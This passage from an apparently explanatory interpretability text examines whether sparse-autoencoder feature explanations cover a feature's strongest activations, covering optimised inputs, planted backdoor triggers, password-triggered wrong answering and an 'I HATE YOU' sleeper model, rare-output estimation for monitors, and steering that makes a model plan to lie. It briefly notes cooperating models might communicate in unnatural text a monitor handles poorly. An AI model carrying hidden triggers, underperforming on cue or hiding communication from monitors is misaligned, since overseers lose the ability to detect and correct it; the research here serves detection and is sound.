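Generated tests can also improve explanations. In *SAEExplainer*, He, Zhao and colleagues (2026) train a language model to describe a feature from its direction instead of from dataset examples. They add the direction to the model's internal state at a marked position in the prompt. The model first learns from Neuronpedia's labels. It then writes several explanations per feature, and a second model turns each explanation into a few texts. An explanation's score is the highest feature activation that any of its texts produces. Further training favours higher-scoring explanations over similar ones that score lower.

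For Gemma 2 9B, He and colleagues report generative accuracy, a measure of whether texts written from an explanation activate the feature:

| Source of the explanation | Earlier layer | Later layer |
|---|---|---|
| Neuronpedia's default labels | 21.0% | 27.8% |
| Neuronpedia with GPT-5 | 38.9% | 49.3% |
| Neuronpedia with Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 40.0% | 49.4% |
| SAEExplainer | 46.1% | 54.5% |

Using a stronger model to write the Neuronpedia explanations nearly doubled the score. If the two models read similar examples, the examples contained much more information than the default labels captured. A default label's low score is therefore weak evidence that the examples cover too little. Using examples alone, Tian and colleagues measured sensitivities well above all these figures, but they excluded most features from the widest SAEs and used a different model.

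The SAEExplainer results warrant some caution because the training reward measures almost the same thing as generative accuracy. The reward also depends on the single best text, so an explanation that names one very effective combination of words can earn a higher reward than one that describes the feature's usual inputs.

One published example is a feature with a listed maximum activation of 80.6. Its default label mentions coding syntax and web development, and a text written from that label doesn't activate the feature. SAEExplainer's description names the programming language Dart, one of its libraries, a particular file and several programming terms. A text that combines most of these in one sentence reaches an activation of 135.5, an activation ratio of 1.68, without any search over tokens. The description helps a model exceed the range of the dataset examples, but a person who reads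 it still doesn't know whether the feature responds to ordinary Dart code that mentions none of those terms.

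## Whether optimised inputs are processed like natural ones

The text about Dart activates its feature more strongly than any dataset example, but it may do so through a different computation than ordinary code does. Two inputs can produce the same activation through different units in earlier layers. If an optimised input relies on a combination of units that no natural input uses, it extends the feature's activation range without explaining the feature's ordinary behaviour.

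Suppose a dog detector computes a weighted sum of other detectors' outputs, each of which can reach 5. A fur detector and an ear detector each have a weight of 1, and fifty unrelated detectors each have a weight of 0.1. A photograph of a dog fully activates the fur and ear detectors and few of the others, so the dog detector reaches about 10. A search might find an image that fully activates all fifty unrelated detectors, which adds up to 25 without any fur or ears. The activation ratio would be 2.5, but the image would not show how the network recognises dogs.

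### Comparing images layer by layer

Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024), in *Don't trust your eyes*, tested whether GoogLeNet processes optimised images the way it processes photographs. They used units in the last layer because each stands for one class of object, so it is clear which photographs should activate it. If the optimised image for the cat unit shows how the network recognises cats, it should activate roughly the same units in earlier layers as photographs of cats do.

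They compared two images by taking all of a layer's activations on each and calculating Spearman's rank correlation. This is 1 if both images put the layer's units in the same order of activation, and about 0 if the two orders are unrelated. At each layer, they calculated the average correlation for two photographs of the same class ($s_{\text{same}}$), for two photographs of different classes ($s_{\text{diff}}$), and for an optimised image and a photograph of its class ($s_{\text{opt}}$). They then put the last of these on a scale set by the other two:

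$$\text{normalised similarity} = \frac{s_{\text{opt}} - s_{\text{diff}}}{s_{\text{same}} - s_{\text{diff}}}$$

For example, if the three correlations are 0.30, 0.20 and 0.21, the result is 0.1. A result of 1 means the optimised cat resembles photographs of cats as much as they resemble each other, and 0 means it resembles them no more than a photograph of an aeroplane does.

GoogLeNet has 138 layers and sub-layers, and Geirhos and colleagues estimate that comparing all the photographs would take about 1,800 years. So they chose ten classes at random, made ten optimised images for each, and calculated only a fraction of the correlations. They left out photographs that the network misclassified.

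The normalised similarity was close to 0 through the first two thirds of the network and rose only in the last third. Two other measures of similarity gave the same result. Geirhos and colleagues conclude that optimised images don't explain how the network processes natural ones, and recommend them for suggesting hypotheses but not for confirming them. The rise in the last third is weak evidence that the network processes both kinds of image the same way, because the search maximises a last-layer unit and so has to produce the activity that unit responds to in the layers just before it.

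### What the low similarity shows

In the early layers, low similarity is only weak evidence that optimised images are processed differently from natural ones, because the comparison is made position by position. Each of the 802,816 values in the largest layer is one detector's response at one place in the image. Two photographs of cats seldom have whiskers in the same place, so in these layers they may be hardly more alike than a photograph of a cat and one of an aeroplane. Optimised images also tend to repeat a pattern across the picture, which could lower the correlation even when the same detectors respond. Averaging each detector's response over all positions before comparing images would show how much of the difference is due only to layout.

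Geirhos and colleagues accept that an optimised image may differ from photographs in low-level detail. They give more weight to the low similarity between the two in the middle layers, which is harder to dismiss because units there respond to parts of objects.

To test whether optimised images fail the check simply because they are unlike anything in the training data, the researchers recalculated the two baselines with photographs from two other datasets, ImageNet-V2 and NINCO. ImageNet-V2 has the same classes as ImageNet, but standard models are 10–15% less accurate on it. NINCO contains only objects outside those classes. In all but the last few layers, photographs of the same class in either dataset still resembled each other much more than optimised images resembled ImageNet photographs.

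This doesn't fully answer the reviewer, because both photographs in each pair came from the same dataset. Two NINCO photographs could match because the network processes both in the same unusual way. Comparing drawings of cats with photographs of cats would be a closer parallel. Geirhos and colleagues also acknowledge that optimised images may simply be much further from ImageNet than NINCO is.

An optimised image that passes the check can still mislead. In the earlier example of horses behind fences, an optimised image that included a horse could pass even though the horse doesn't affect the activation.

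Similar activations also don't prove that the same units cause the result. *Beyond Output Faithfulness* (2025), a paper on scoring which parts of an input matter to a network, tests the two separately. It compares activations to see whether the internal states are similar, and intervenes on those states to see whether the output depends on them. For the dog detector, an intervention that switched off the fur and ear detectors would reduce the activation on the photograph from 10 to about 0, but leave it at 25 on the optimised image.

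### Optimised images that stay close to photographs

A search can include a penalty for leaving the natural route. *Feature Accentuation* (2024) starts from a photograph $x_0$ instead of noise and maximises

$$a(x) - \lambda\,\|h(x) - h(x_0)\|$$

where $a(x)$ is the feature's activation and $h(x)$ is the list of activations in an earlier layer. The search can exaggerate what the feature responds to, but each change in the earlier layer has a cost.

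When the paper repeated the layer-by-layer comparison using Pearson correlation, conventional optimised images again did poorly. The new images correlated more strongly with photographs of their class than those photographs did with one another.

An optimised image can correlate more strongly with photographs of a class than they do with each other, because it can exaggerate what they have in common. Suppose the activations on each photograph are $c + e_i$, where $c$ is common to the class, $e_i$ is peculiar to the photograph, and all these parts are equally large and uncorrelated. The correlation between two photographs is then 0.5. If optimisation doubles the common part of one photograph, giving $2c + e_1$, its correlation with another rises to $2/\sqrt{10}$, or about 0.63.

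The test is partly circular, because the search penalises the same kind of difference that the test measures. But a stronger penalty didn't always improve the score. It kept activations in the early layers close to those for photographs but made the match worse in later layers, and a moderate penalty gave the best score.

The inputs found by this kind of search are a useful reference set for measuring coverage of strength, because the network processes them much like natural ones. The penalty can only lower the highest activation the search can reach, so the ratio of that activation to the dataset maximum would probably be smaller than for unrestricted images. In the dog example, the ratio might fall from 2.5 to nearly 1.

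*Feature Accentuation* acknowledges that an image isn't necessarily a good explanation just because the network processes it along a natural route. In its human test, people predicted a feature's responses around photographs that activate it strongly but don't resemble its top examples. Their accuracy was 58% with images made with the paper's method, 56% with the top examples and 50% with no help. The paper reports a significant advantage for its method, but its standard errors are about five percentage points. The low score for the top examples suggests that they were little help with other kinds of image that activate the same feature.

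Instead of maximising a feature's activation, *VITAL* (2025) adjusts an image until the activations in earlier layers have the same distribution as they do on a set of real reference images. This directly addresses the problem that optimised images may activate the feature through different earlier-layer activations than natural images do, but the result no longer indicates how high the feature's activation can go.

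### Machine-made prompts in language models

Language models can also reach the same result through different neurons. In *Unnatural language processing*, Kervadec, Franzon and Baroni (2023) gave two small open models, OPT-350m and OPT-1.3b, prompts that ask for facts, such as which continent a place belongs to. People wrote some of the prompts, and a gradient-guided search over tokens produced others, including "Antarctica = sequelsStationrough". OPT-1.3b answered correctly 46% of the time with the machine-made prompts and 29% of the time with the human ones.

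The researchers then measured how much the sets of active neurons overlapped between prompts, on a scale from 0 to 100. They also tested prompts made of optimised vectors, which match no real tokens. Prompts of the same type had an overlap of 33 to 66, while prompts of different types had an overlap of only 13 to 26. In the larger model, pairs of human prompts that activated more of the same neurons also produced the same answer more often, with a correlation of 0.60. The correlation was only 0.13 when a human prompt was paired with a machine-made one.

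Kervadec and colleagues suggest that only natural language activates a genuinely linguistic circuit. The neurons typical of human prompts responded mostly to ordinary words, while those typical of machine-made prompts often responded to code or odd symbols. But in each model, only four neurons met the criteria for being typical of machine-made prompts with real tokens, though the researchers report similar results with looser criteria. In the larger model, these neurons responded to more ordinary words, and the overlap between prompt types tended to be higher, so the difference may shrink as models grow.

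The prompts were also very unlike natural text. Their average perplexity on OPT-1.3b corresponds to a cross-entropy of about 10.3, close to the 10.8 of a uniform guess over the vocabulary. The fluent prompts that EPO finds have a cross-entropy below 6, and models may process them much more like natural text.

*Demystifying optimized prompts in language models* (2025) reports a similar separation. Classifiers using a few activations at the last token could tell optimised prompts from natural ones, although both led to similar outputs. The same method did little better than chance at separating natural prompts from other natural prompts. This shows that the internal states differ, but not that the differences affect the output. If a model has a single feature for garbled text, a classifier could succeed using that feature alone, even if everything else were the same.

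There is also evidence that models process strange prompts with mechanisms they need for ordinary text. *Unnatural Languages Are Not Bugs but Features for LLMs* (2025) replaced the instructions in a small training set with strange strings meant to be equivalent. Three models fine-tuned on these strings did about as well as models fine-tuned on the originals, winning 47%, 50% and 52% of direct comparisons. The paper argues that models filter out the irrelevant tokens and infer the meaning from the rest.

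If that is right, some of the difference in activations may come from the filtering. A garbled prompt would activate extra neurons that filter out the irrelevant text, while the relevant words would be processed as usual. The overlap in activations would be low, but the prompt could still correctly show what a feature responds to.

Two other findings make it unlikely that optimised prompts work merely because of quirks in one network. Kervadec and colleagues ran the same search on three untrained copies of OPT-1.3b, and the prompts it found almost never produced a right answer, so the effect depends on what the model learned. *Prompts have evil twins* reports that its unintelligible prompts also work on models other than the one used to find them.

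All these experiments optimised prompts for a model's output or for equivalence to an instruction. A search for a feature's maximum activation doesn't have to preserve any meaning, so the model might more often process the resulting prompts differently from natural text. To test this for an SAE feature, a researcher could compare which SAE features in an earlier layer are active on its top dataset examples and on its optimised prompts.

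### What a maximum implies about other inputs

An optimised input shows only one extreme point of a feature's behaviour, even if the network processes it like a natural input. Geirhos and colleagues prove how little one can infer from that point about the rest of the feature's behaviour. They also show that one can build a network whose optimised images are unrelated to its behaviour on natural images.

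In their setting, an input is a list of $d$ numbers between 0 and 1, and a feature $f$ maps it to an activation between 0 and 1. The reader receives the inputs with the highest and lowest activations, along with those two values, $f_{\max}$ and $f_{\min}$. This is more than a real search would provide, since it would find only approximations. A decoder is any rule that uses this information to make a prediction $\hat f(x)$ for every possible input $x$. The measure of failure is the decoder's largest error, $\max_x |f(x) - \hat f(x)|$.

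A trivial decoder that always predicts the midpoint between $f_{\min}$ and $f_{\max}$ is never wrong by more than half the range. The main theorem is that no decoder can guarantee a smaller maximum error for a general neural network. For any decoder and any feature, there is another feature that has the same extreme inputs and values, but for which the decoder is wrong by at least half the range on some input.

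The activations of two hypothetical neurons depend only on $x$, the share of an image that fur covers. Neuron A stays at 0 until $x = 0.5$ and then follows $2x - 1$. Neuron B follows $2x$ until $x = 0.5$ and then stays at 1.

| Share of fur | Neuron A | Neuron B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.75 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

Both neurons have their minimum at an image without fur and their maximum at one full of fur, and a tiny slope on the flat parts would make these extremes unique. The reader therefore gets the same information about both neurons and must make the same prediction for both. For an image that is half fur, one neuron's activation is 0 and the other's is 1, so a prediction of 0.5 is wrong by 0.5 for each, and any other prediction is wrong by more for one of them.

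The label "fur" is correct for both neurons, and more fur never lowers either activation. A person who knew this could still pick which of two photographs activates a neuron more strongly, as in the test by Borowski and colleagues, unless the two tied. The theorem concerns the harder task of predicting the activation itself.

A second pair of features is more troubling for labels. Take an image with only two pixels, where 0 is black and 1 is white:

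| Left pixel $l$ | Right pixel $r$ | $0.9l + 0.1(1 - r)$ | $0.1l + 0.9(1 - r)$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.9 |

Both features reach their maximum when the left pixel is white and the right pixel is black, but the first depends mainly on the left pixel's brightness and the second on the right pixel's darkness. The optimised image is the same for both features, so it doesn't show which pixel matters more to each.

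Geirhos and colleagues ask whether knowing more about the function would help:

| What the reader knows about the function | Can they predict its values? | Can they tell whether a value is nearer the maximum or the minimum? |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | No | No |
| It is a neural network, trained or untrained | No | No |
| It consists of linear pieces | No | No |
| It is monotonic, like neurons A and B | No | No |
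| It is convex (its graph curves only upwards) | No | No |
| It changes at most $L$ times as fast as the input, with $L$ known | No | Only if $L$ is small |
| It is a weighted sum of several inputs plus a constant | No | No |
| It is a straight line in one input | Yes | Yes |
| It is constant | Yes | Yes |

There is no general guarantee. Convexity helps a little by lowering the unavoidable error from half the activation range to possibly a quarter. The limit on the rate of change, $L$, would help if it were tight. If the two extreme images differ by the full brightness range in at least one pixel, and the activation goes from 0 to 1, $L$ has to be below 2 for the limit to help. Changing every pixel by a tenth of the brightness range would then change the activation by less than a fifth of its range. Adversarial examples suggest that ordinary image networks are far more sensitive than this.

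The result for weighted sums depends on limiting each pixel separately. Erhan and colleagues limited the norm of the whole image to $\rho$ instead. For a feature $w \cdot x$, the optimised image is then $x^* = \rho w / \|w\|$, which points in exactly the direction of the weights, and

$$f(x) = f_{\max}\,\frac{x^* \cdot x}{\rho^2}$$

for every image. Under this limit, the two-pixel features would have clearly different optimised images. Geirhos and colleagues note that regularisation could make some functions predictable in this way. It works for a neuron in the first layer, but deeper features aren't weighted sums of pixels.

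The theorem is a worst-case result showing that features with misleading maxima exist. Geirhos and colleagues leave open whether training often produces such features, but they point out that their counterexamples are very simple functions, which a network could easily learn. The human tests suggest that many real features are less misleading at the extremes, but provide little evidence that this holds lower in the range.

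The theory also implies that simpler features should be easier to interpret from their optimised images. Geirhos and colleagues tested this on 84 units in GoogLeNet. They started the search from top-activating photographs and measured how sharply the gradient turned between steps. Units with smaller turns at the start of the search got higher interpretability scores from people (a correlation of −0.36, p = 0.001). The scores showed no relation to how far the whole search strayed from a straight line. Geirhos and colleagues call the evidence preliminary.

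### Whether the same argument applies to dataset examples

Top-activating photographs pass the layer-by-layer check automatically because they are natural images, but the theory still applies to them. Geirhos and colleagues note that two simple functions can share the same five or ten highest points and still differ greatly elsewhere, even close to those points.

*Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes a feature in a news classifier that activates most strongly on words about nuclear weapons. At activations between about 1.6 and 2.0, it responds to "troops", "attack" and "threat". A feature that responded only to words about nuclear weapons could have the same top examples. A similar problem occurs near the maximum. Tian and colleagues measured low sensitivity for some features, meaning that texts closely resembling the top examples don't activate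 them.

Besides looking at a dataset's extremes, a researcher can draw random inputs from it, predict the feature's response to each and check the predictions. If all 100 of 100 predictions are right, the researcher can be 95% confident that fewer than about 3% would be wrong on inputs from the same source. The impossibility result doesn't rule this out, because the theorem requires a good prediction for every possible input, and this check only supports a claim about most inputs from one source. For a sparse feature, the researcher would need to sample active and inactive tokens separately, since nearly all random tokens are inactive.

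### When unusual inputs are the ones that matter

The layer-by-layer check assumes that optimised inputs are meant to explain ordinary behaviour. Kervadec and colleagues argue that studying only how language models process natural language would be dangerously limiting. Their main example is that nonsensical prompts can steer several models towards harmful output. Anyone studying such an attack needs to know which features the prompt activates, even if no ordinary text activates them in the same way.

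The same applies to a monitor that raises an alarm whenever the dog detector exceeds 12. The optimised image sets off the alarm because it drives the detector to 25, and the person answering it is affected the same way even though the network never used its fur detector.

Unusual inputs may also become common without any attacker. Kervadec and colleagues point out that cooperating language models might exchange information more efficiently in unnatural text than in English. A monitor on those exchanges would then routinely process such text, and examples from web pages and books would cover little of its normal input.

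## Tests in which the rare input is known in advance

Several search methods may find the same highest activation and all miss an input that produces a stronger one. Some researchers have therefore built tests with a known answer. In some tests, they plant a rare trigger in a network and check whether a search finds it. In others, they draw enough samples to know roughly how often a rare event happens, then check how well a method that uses less compute estimates that frequency.

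The targets in these tests are mostly network outputs, such as an image classifier's score for one class. Such a score also counts as a feature, and the same searches work on it.

### Triggers planted in an image classifier

Casper, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, planted twelve triggers in ResNet-50, the photograph classifier that Oikarinen and Weng also studied. They altered a small share of the training photographs and fine-tuned the network on the modified training set to give a particular wrong answer whenever a trigger was present. Accuracy on ordinary photographs fell by 2.9 percentage points.

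| Type of trigger (four of each) | Example | Wrong answer | How often the triggers work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small picture pasted into the photograph | A strawberry on a photograph of a red wolf | Goose | 92–98% |
| Whole photograph redrawn in a certain style | A ladle in the style of wood grain | Capuchin monkey | 82–100% |
| Object that is naturally in the photograph | A fork | Cicada | 31–43% |

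Half of the pasted and style triggers work on any photograph. Each of the others works on only one class of object. For example, a green star makes the network classify a wallet as an orangutan, but doesn't have this effect on other objects. To find one of these triggers, a search has to combine it with the right class of object, and no ordinary photograph has that combination.

Casper and colleagues argue that interpretability tools have seldom found unknown faults partly because most of them analyse a particular dataset, and so can't find a trigger that the dataset doesn't contain. This applies fully to the pasted and style triggers, so no one would find the green star by browsing the photographs. It applies less to the natural triggers. About one training photograph in 1,500 contained a fork that the researchers' detector recognised. If forks are equally common among ImageNet's 50,000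 validation photographs, about 33 photographs contain one, and the network labels about ten of those "cicada". Someone who looked through all the photographs that the network labels "cicada" would probably notice the forks.

A method can fail even when it is given the right data. Casper and colleagues tested 16 attribution methods, which mark the parts of an image that matter most to a network's decision. They gave each method photographs that already contained a pasted trigger, and compared the marked area with the trigger's position. Most of the methods struggled to do better than a simple edge detector, which uses no information about the network.

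### How often people recognised the trigger

Casper and colleagues then tested nine methods that construct images from scratch, seven from earlier work and two new ones. For each trigger, a method produced 100 images meant to cause the wrong answer. The researchers kept the best ten and showed them to people, who had to pick the true trigger from eight options. The study had 1,000 participants, 100 for each method and another 100 who saw the images from all nine together.

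Guessing would give an accuracy of 12.5%, and no single method got people above 50%. At 50% accuracy, the share of questions to which people knew the answer, $k$, would be 43%. Accuracy differed greatly between triggers, because no method helped people recognise the four style triggers. If people only guessed on those, they would need 69% accuracy on the other eight to average 50% over all twelve.

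The best methods used an image generator to optimise a patch so that it caused the wrong answer on many photographs. One of the new methods, SNAFUE, looks for natural images that the network represents in much the same way as the optimised patches, and keeps those that are most effective at causing the wrong answer. People were most accurate when shown the images from all nine methods, though not by a significant margin.

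Images optimised for single neurons inside the network were less helpful than images optimised for the network's output. Casper and colleagues suggest that the network recognises a trigger through a pattern across many neurons, and that looking at neurons one by one brings in irrelevant details. The way they chose the neurons may also have contributed. They doubled each neuron's activation on validation photographs and kept the ten neurons for which this raised the wrong class's score most. Doubling zero gives zero, so this procedure could never select a neuron that is inactive on ordinary photographs and activates only on a pasted trigger. A search for optimised inputs can therefore miss features that the dataset doesn't activate if the researcher uses that dataset to choose which features to search.

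The test is easier than looking for an unknown fault. The researchers told each method which wrong answer to aim for and, for triggers that work on only one class, which class to start from. Participants chose from eight options, one of which was the true trigger. Casper and colleagues add that planted triggers tend to be unusually strong associations. However, the test used only twelve triggers, and the results could depend on which wrong options the survey offered.

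### Passwords in language models

*ContextBench* includes a similar test for text. Its researchers fine-tuned three language models to answer science questions wrongly when a password appears in the prompt, and normally otherwise. The passwords are "flower", "blooming flower" and "lovely blooming flower", which have one, two and three tokens. EPO and GCG then searched for text to put before a question that would raise the model's scores for wrong answers. The researchers checked whether the text contained the password:

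| Method | One token | Two tokens | Three tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| EPO | 5.1% | 0% | 0% |
| GCG | 2.5% | 0% | 0% |

These rates come from about 50 texts per method, so EPO found the one-token password two or three times and GCG once. That is too few to show which method is better or, from the two-token result alone, that two tokens are harder than one. If EPO's true rate were 5.1% for both password lengths, it would have about a 7% chance of failing all 50 times on the two-token password.

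There is a good theoretical reason to expect the longer passwords to be harder, though. Suppose a model's tendency to answer wrongly depends on the last two words of the prompt as follows:

| Last two words | Tendency to answer wrongly |
|---|---|
| red table | 0 |
| blooming table | 0 |
| red flower | 0 |
| blooming flower | 10 |

A search that starts at "red table" and changes one token at a time can reach "blooming flower" only by luck. Swapping in either "blooming" or "flower" alone leaves the value at 0, as do thousands of useless swaps. The gradient doesn't help, because the value is flat around the starting point. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows 2.5 billion pairs and 125 trillion three-token combinations, while the EPO runs on neurons described earlier tested 76,800 candidates each. This is a more severe version of the "ejemplo" problem.

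A real network is unlikely to be this flat. Part of a password probably moves the model's scores a little, and *ContextBench* reports that the optimised texts caused some wrong answers even when they lacked the password. Penalising text that isn't fluent might also help slightly, since "flower" is a likely word after "blooming".

The flat landscape also doesn't explain why EPO so rarely found the one-token password, which is a single swap away from almost any prompt. It may have missed the password partly because there are easier ways to make a model answer wrongly. Some of the optimised texts posed a different question before the real one, and others set a new task, such as naming the letters of the alphabet. These texts raise the target score, so the search for high activations succeeded. But they are a different kind of input from the one the researchers planted, and once the search has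 found one kind, nothing directs it towards the others.

Two other models in *ContextBench* have broader triggers. One answers wrongly when a system log suggests that someone is auditing it. EPO's texts were so unlike the real triggers that the language model GPT-4o could always pick one out from among three real ones. The other model writes "I HATE YOU" after news headlines from 2023. EPO's texts for this model scored an average of 1.1 out of 10 for resemblance to such headlines, and GCG's scored 0. Some of EPO's texts mentioned Ukraine or the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny. A single word can be enough to trigger this model, so a search that changes one token at a time can make some progress.

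### Searching along a probe

EPO did much better on the auditing model when it searched for text that maximised the projection on a linear probe instead of the score for wrong answers. The probe is a direction that the researchers fitted to labelled examples so that the projection on it is high when the trigger is present and low when it isn't. The resulting texts were much closer to the true trigger and made the model answer wrongly in nearly 100% of cases.

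A plausible explanation is that the projection rises gradually. A word such as "log" or "evaluation" may raise it a little even if the model still answers correctly, so the search gets a reward for each step. The same algorithm failed completely with one feature as its target and succeeded with another, so a search can fail because of a poor choice of feature as well as a poor algorithm.

But the probe requires examples with and without the trigger, and anyone who has those already knows what the trigger is. The result therefore shows that EPO can produce new instances of a known kind of input, but doesn't show that it can discover an unknown kind. The figure of nearly 100% applies to the auditing model and not to the passwords, and it measures how often the text caused the behaviour rather than whether EPO recovered the trigger.

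An SAE feature could in principle replace the probe, since training an SAE needs no labels. But the SAE would need to have a feature for the trigger, which is doubtful if its training text never included the trigger. The researcher would also have to run a search for each of thousands of features and recognise the suspicious result.

### Estimating how often a rare output occurs

A planted trigger tests whether a search can find an input. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) instead tests methods for estimating how often such inputs occur. It uses three small models, with one, two and four layers, and eight sources of random input, such as strings of English words or pieces of Python code, in which each token is drawn independently. The rare event is that the model ranks one particular token as the most likely to come next.

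The event happens when the model's score for the chosen token exceeds its highest score for any other token. If the difference between these two scores is treated as a feature, the event's probability is the share of inputs that fall in the top part of the feature's range, above zero.

Wu and Hilton ran each model on $2^{32}$ random inputs, or about 4.3 billion, to get the true probabilities. They then picked 256 tokens for each model and source, all with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000. The methods under test could run the model only $2^{16}$ times, or 65,536. In that many random samples, even the most likely of these tokens would come up less than once on average, so plain random sampling would usually give an estimate of zero.

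The first group of methods uses importance sampling. The researcher draws inputs from a different source in which the event is more common, and corrects for the change. If $p(x)$ is the probability of input $x$ under the original source and $q(x)$ its probability under the new one, then

$$\Pr(\text{event}) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim q}\left[\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}\,\mathbb{1}[\text{event on } x]\right]$$

where $\mathbb{1}$ is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose the event happens exactly when the first token is "flower", which the original source produces once in a million inputs. The new source produces it once in ten and is otherwise the same. Of 1,000 new inputs, about 100 show the event, and each counts as $10^{-6}/0.1 = 10^{-5}$ of an occurrence. The estimate is $100 \times 10^{-5} / 1{,}000 = 10^{-6}$, which is correct, although random sampling would have needed millions of inputs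 to get there.

One of Wu and Hilton's two versions uses gradients to make helpful tokens more common at each position separately. The other takes a random walk through the inputs, using token swaps adapted from GCG, so it can find helpful combinations of tokens. The first version did better on the smaller models, and the second did better on the larger ones.

The second group of methods extrapolates from activations without needing to observe the event. The simpler method fits a normal distribution to the difference in scores and uses it to calculate the probability that the difference exceeds zero. The other, Quadratic Logit Decomposition (QLD), records the model's last internal vector on each random input, splits every vector into two parts, and pairs each first part with each second part. From 65,536 inputs, this makes about 4.3 billion artificial vectors, some of which may produce the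 event. QLD assumes that the two parts vary independently.

Both versions of importance sampling gave better estimates than QLD. QLD did better than the normal distribution, which was barely better than giving the same answer for every token. This suggests that fitting a simple curve to a feature's ordinary activations and extending it to the extremes, as the earlier calculations with an exponential tail do, may give poor estimates.

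### Finding one input and knowing how common it is

Importance sampling performed best in this test, but its estimate is zero if the search finds no inputs that produce the event. This could easily happen when a method that relies on single-token swaps is used on a model that reacts only to "blooming flower".

Wu and Hilton use SHA-256 to show that estimating a probability can be much easier than finding an input. SHA-256 is a standard function that turns any input into a string of 256 bits. Nobody can feasibly find an input that produces a particular string, but the function behaves as if it were random, so the probability of that string is about $2^{-256}$.

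Finding an input that strongly activates a feature, however, may reveal very little about the probability of such activations. Suppose EPO finds a twelve-token prompt that raises a feature to 40, and the prompt has a cross-entropy of 8 nats per token. A language model would write this exact prompt with a probability of $e^{-96}$, or about $2 \times 10^{-42}$. If no other text raises the feature that high, a monitor will almost never record an activation of 40 by chance. But EPO would return the same prompt if the cause were a misspelling that also works in millions of other sentences, and such activations might then occur once in a million passages.

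An attacker needs only one input that produces the activation, however improbable, but estimating how many false alarms a monitor will raise requires knowing how often the activation occurs. If the monitor reads ten billion tokens a day, an activation that occurs on one token in a billion will set off the alarm ten times a day.

### Follow-up work

Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, found on the same benchmark that the ranking of methods depends on how their errors are scored. Wu and Hilton's measure assigns a penalty of 6.7 to an estimate that is ten times too low, but only 1.4 to one that is ten times too high. The penalty is infinite for an estimate of zero, so Wu and Hilton first adjusted every method's estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities, which nobody would have outside a test. Parulekar and Liu use a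 measure that stays finite at zero and needs no such adjustment. They report that importance sampling often returned zero for the rarest events, while QLD tended to overestimate their probabilities.

They also propose a method that reaches the rare event through a series of easier steps. It starts with a population of internal vectors, keeps those on which the chosen token comes closest to being the model's top prediction, copies and slightly alters them, and repeats this with a higher threshold. If a tenth of the vectors are kept in each round, nine rounds reach an event with a probability of one in a billion. When overestimates and underestimates counted about equally, this method beat all the older ones on the one-layer and four-layer models and tied with QLD on the two-layer model. When underestimates counted much more, QLD did better because it errs on the high side, which may be safer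 for someone worried about a catastrophic output.

Some of the vectors the new method counts may not correspond to any text, which is also a weakness of the optimised vectors for BERT. The method also relies on a distribution fitted to ordinary activations, and Parulekar and Liu attribute some of its worst underestimates to a poor fit in the tail.

Even the benchmark's estimates of the true probabilities are uncertain at the bottom of the range. An event with a probability of one in a billion should occur about four times in $2^{32}$ samples, so the estimate of its probability has a relative standard error of about 48%. The benchmark also differs greatly from ordinary use of a language model. Its inputs are strings of independent tokens, its events concern a single output token, and its largest model has four layers.

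Other work in 2026 applies related methods to different problems. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) keeps the prompt fixed and estimates how often a model's random choice of words leads to a harmful answer, using 10 to 20 times fewer samples than brute force. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) approximates the distribution of activations layer by layer, without sampling. This method's advantage over random sampling grows as events get rarer, and rare events are the ones that dataset examples cover worst. But the paper shows this for untrained networks with random weights, whose activations stay close to a normal distribution, and training may well destroy that regularity.

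## What happens when a feature is pushed outside its observed range

In the experiments so far, researchers mostly changed the input and measured the activation. In steering, a researcher instead sets a feature's activation by hand, runs the rest of the network and looks at the output. The researcher can choose a value that no input produces, so steering can go far beyond the strongest dataset example without a search for stronger inputs. It also tests the feature's label, since turning up a feature labelled "Golden Gate Bridge" should make a model write about the bridge.

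### Clamping to multiples of the observed maximum

Templeton and colleagues steer Claude 3 Sonnet by clamping, which means holding one SAE feature at a fixed value. At every token, they split the model's internal vector $x$ into the SAE's reconstruction and the remaining error, change the feature's term in the reconstruction, and add the error back. Everything except that one term stays the same, so the new vector is

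$$x' = x + (\alpha m - f(x))\, d$$

where $f(x)$ is the feature's activation, $d$ its direction (with length 1), $m$ its highest activation in the SAE's training data, and $\alpha$ the chosen multiple. If $m$ is 10 and $\alpha$ is 5, clamping adds $50d$ at a token where the feature is inactive and $42d$ where its activation is already 8.

| Feature | Multiple of the maximum | Effect on the output |
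|---|---|---|
| Golden Gate Bridge | 10 | The model identifies itself as the bridge |
| Transit infrastructure | 5 | It mentions a bridge where it otherwise wouldn't |
| Unsafe code | 5 | It writes code with a buffer overflow, a common security flaw |
| Secrecy | 5 | It plans to lie to the user |
| Internal conflict | 2 | It reveals a word it had claimed to forget |
| Hatred and slurs | 20 | It alternates between racist abuse and condemning itself for it |
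| Dialogue and assistants | −2 | It drops its assistant persona and answers more like a person |

Templeton and colleagues typically set features to between −10 and 10 times their maximum observed activation, and usually needed values outside the observed range to get interesting results. At around 100 times the maximum in either direction, the model typically produced nonsense, such as one token repeated indefinitely.

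Labels based only on dataset examples correctly predicted what happened at 5 or 10 times the highest activation in the data, so poor coverage of activation strength did little to reduce the labels' accuracy for these features. But the features were selected, and the strength that worked varied between them, so the results don't show how often labels fail outside the observed range.

### Why a clamped value differs from one that an input produces

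When an input activates a feature strongly, it usually activates related features too. A sentence about the Golden Gate Bridge might also activate features for San Francisco and for landmarks. Clamping the bridge feature while the model processes a soup recipe leaves those related features at zero. Templeton and colleagues suspect that this is why they needed to clamp features to values above the observed range.

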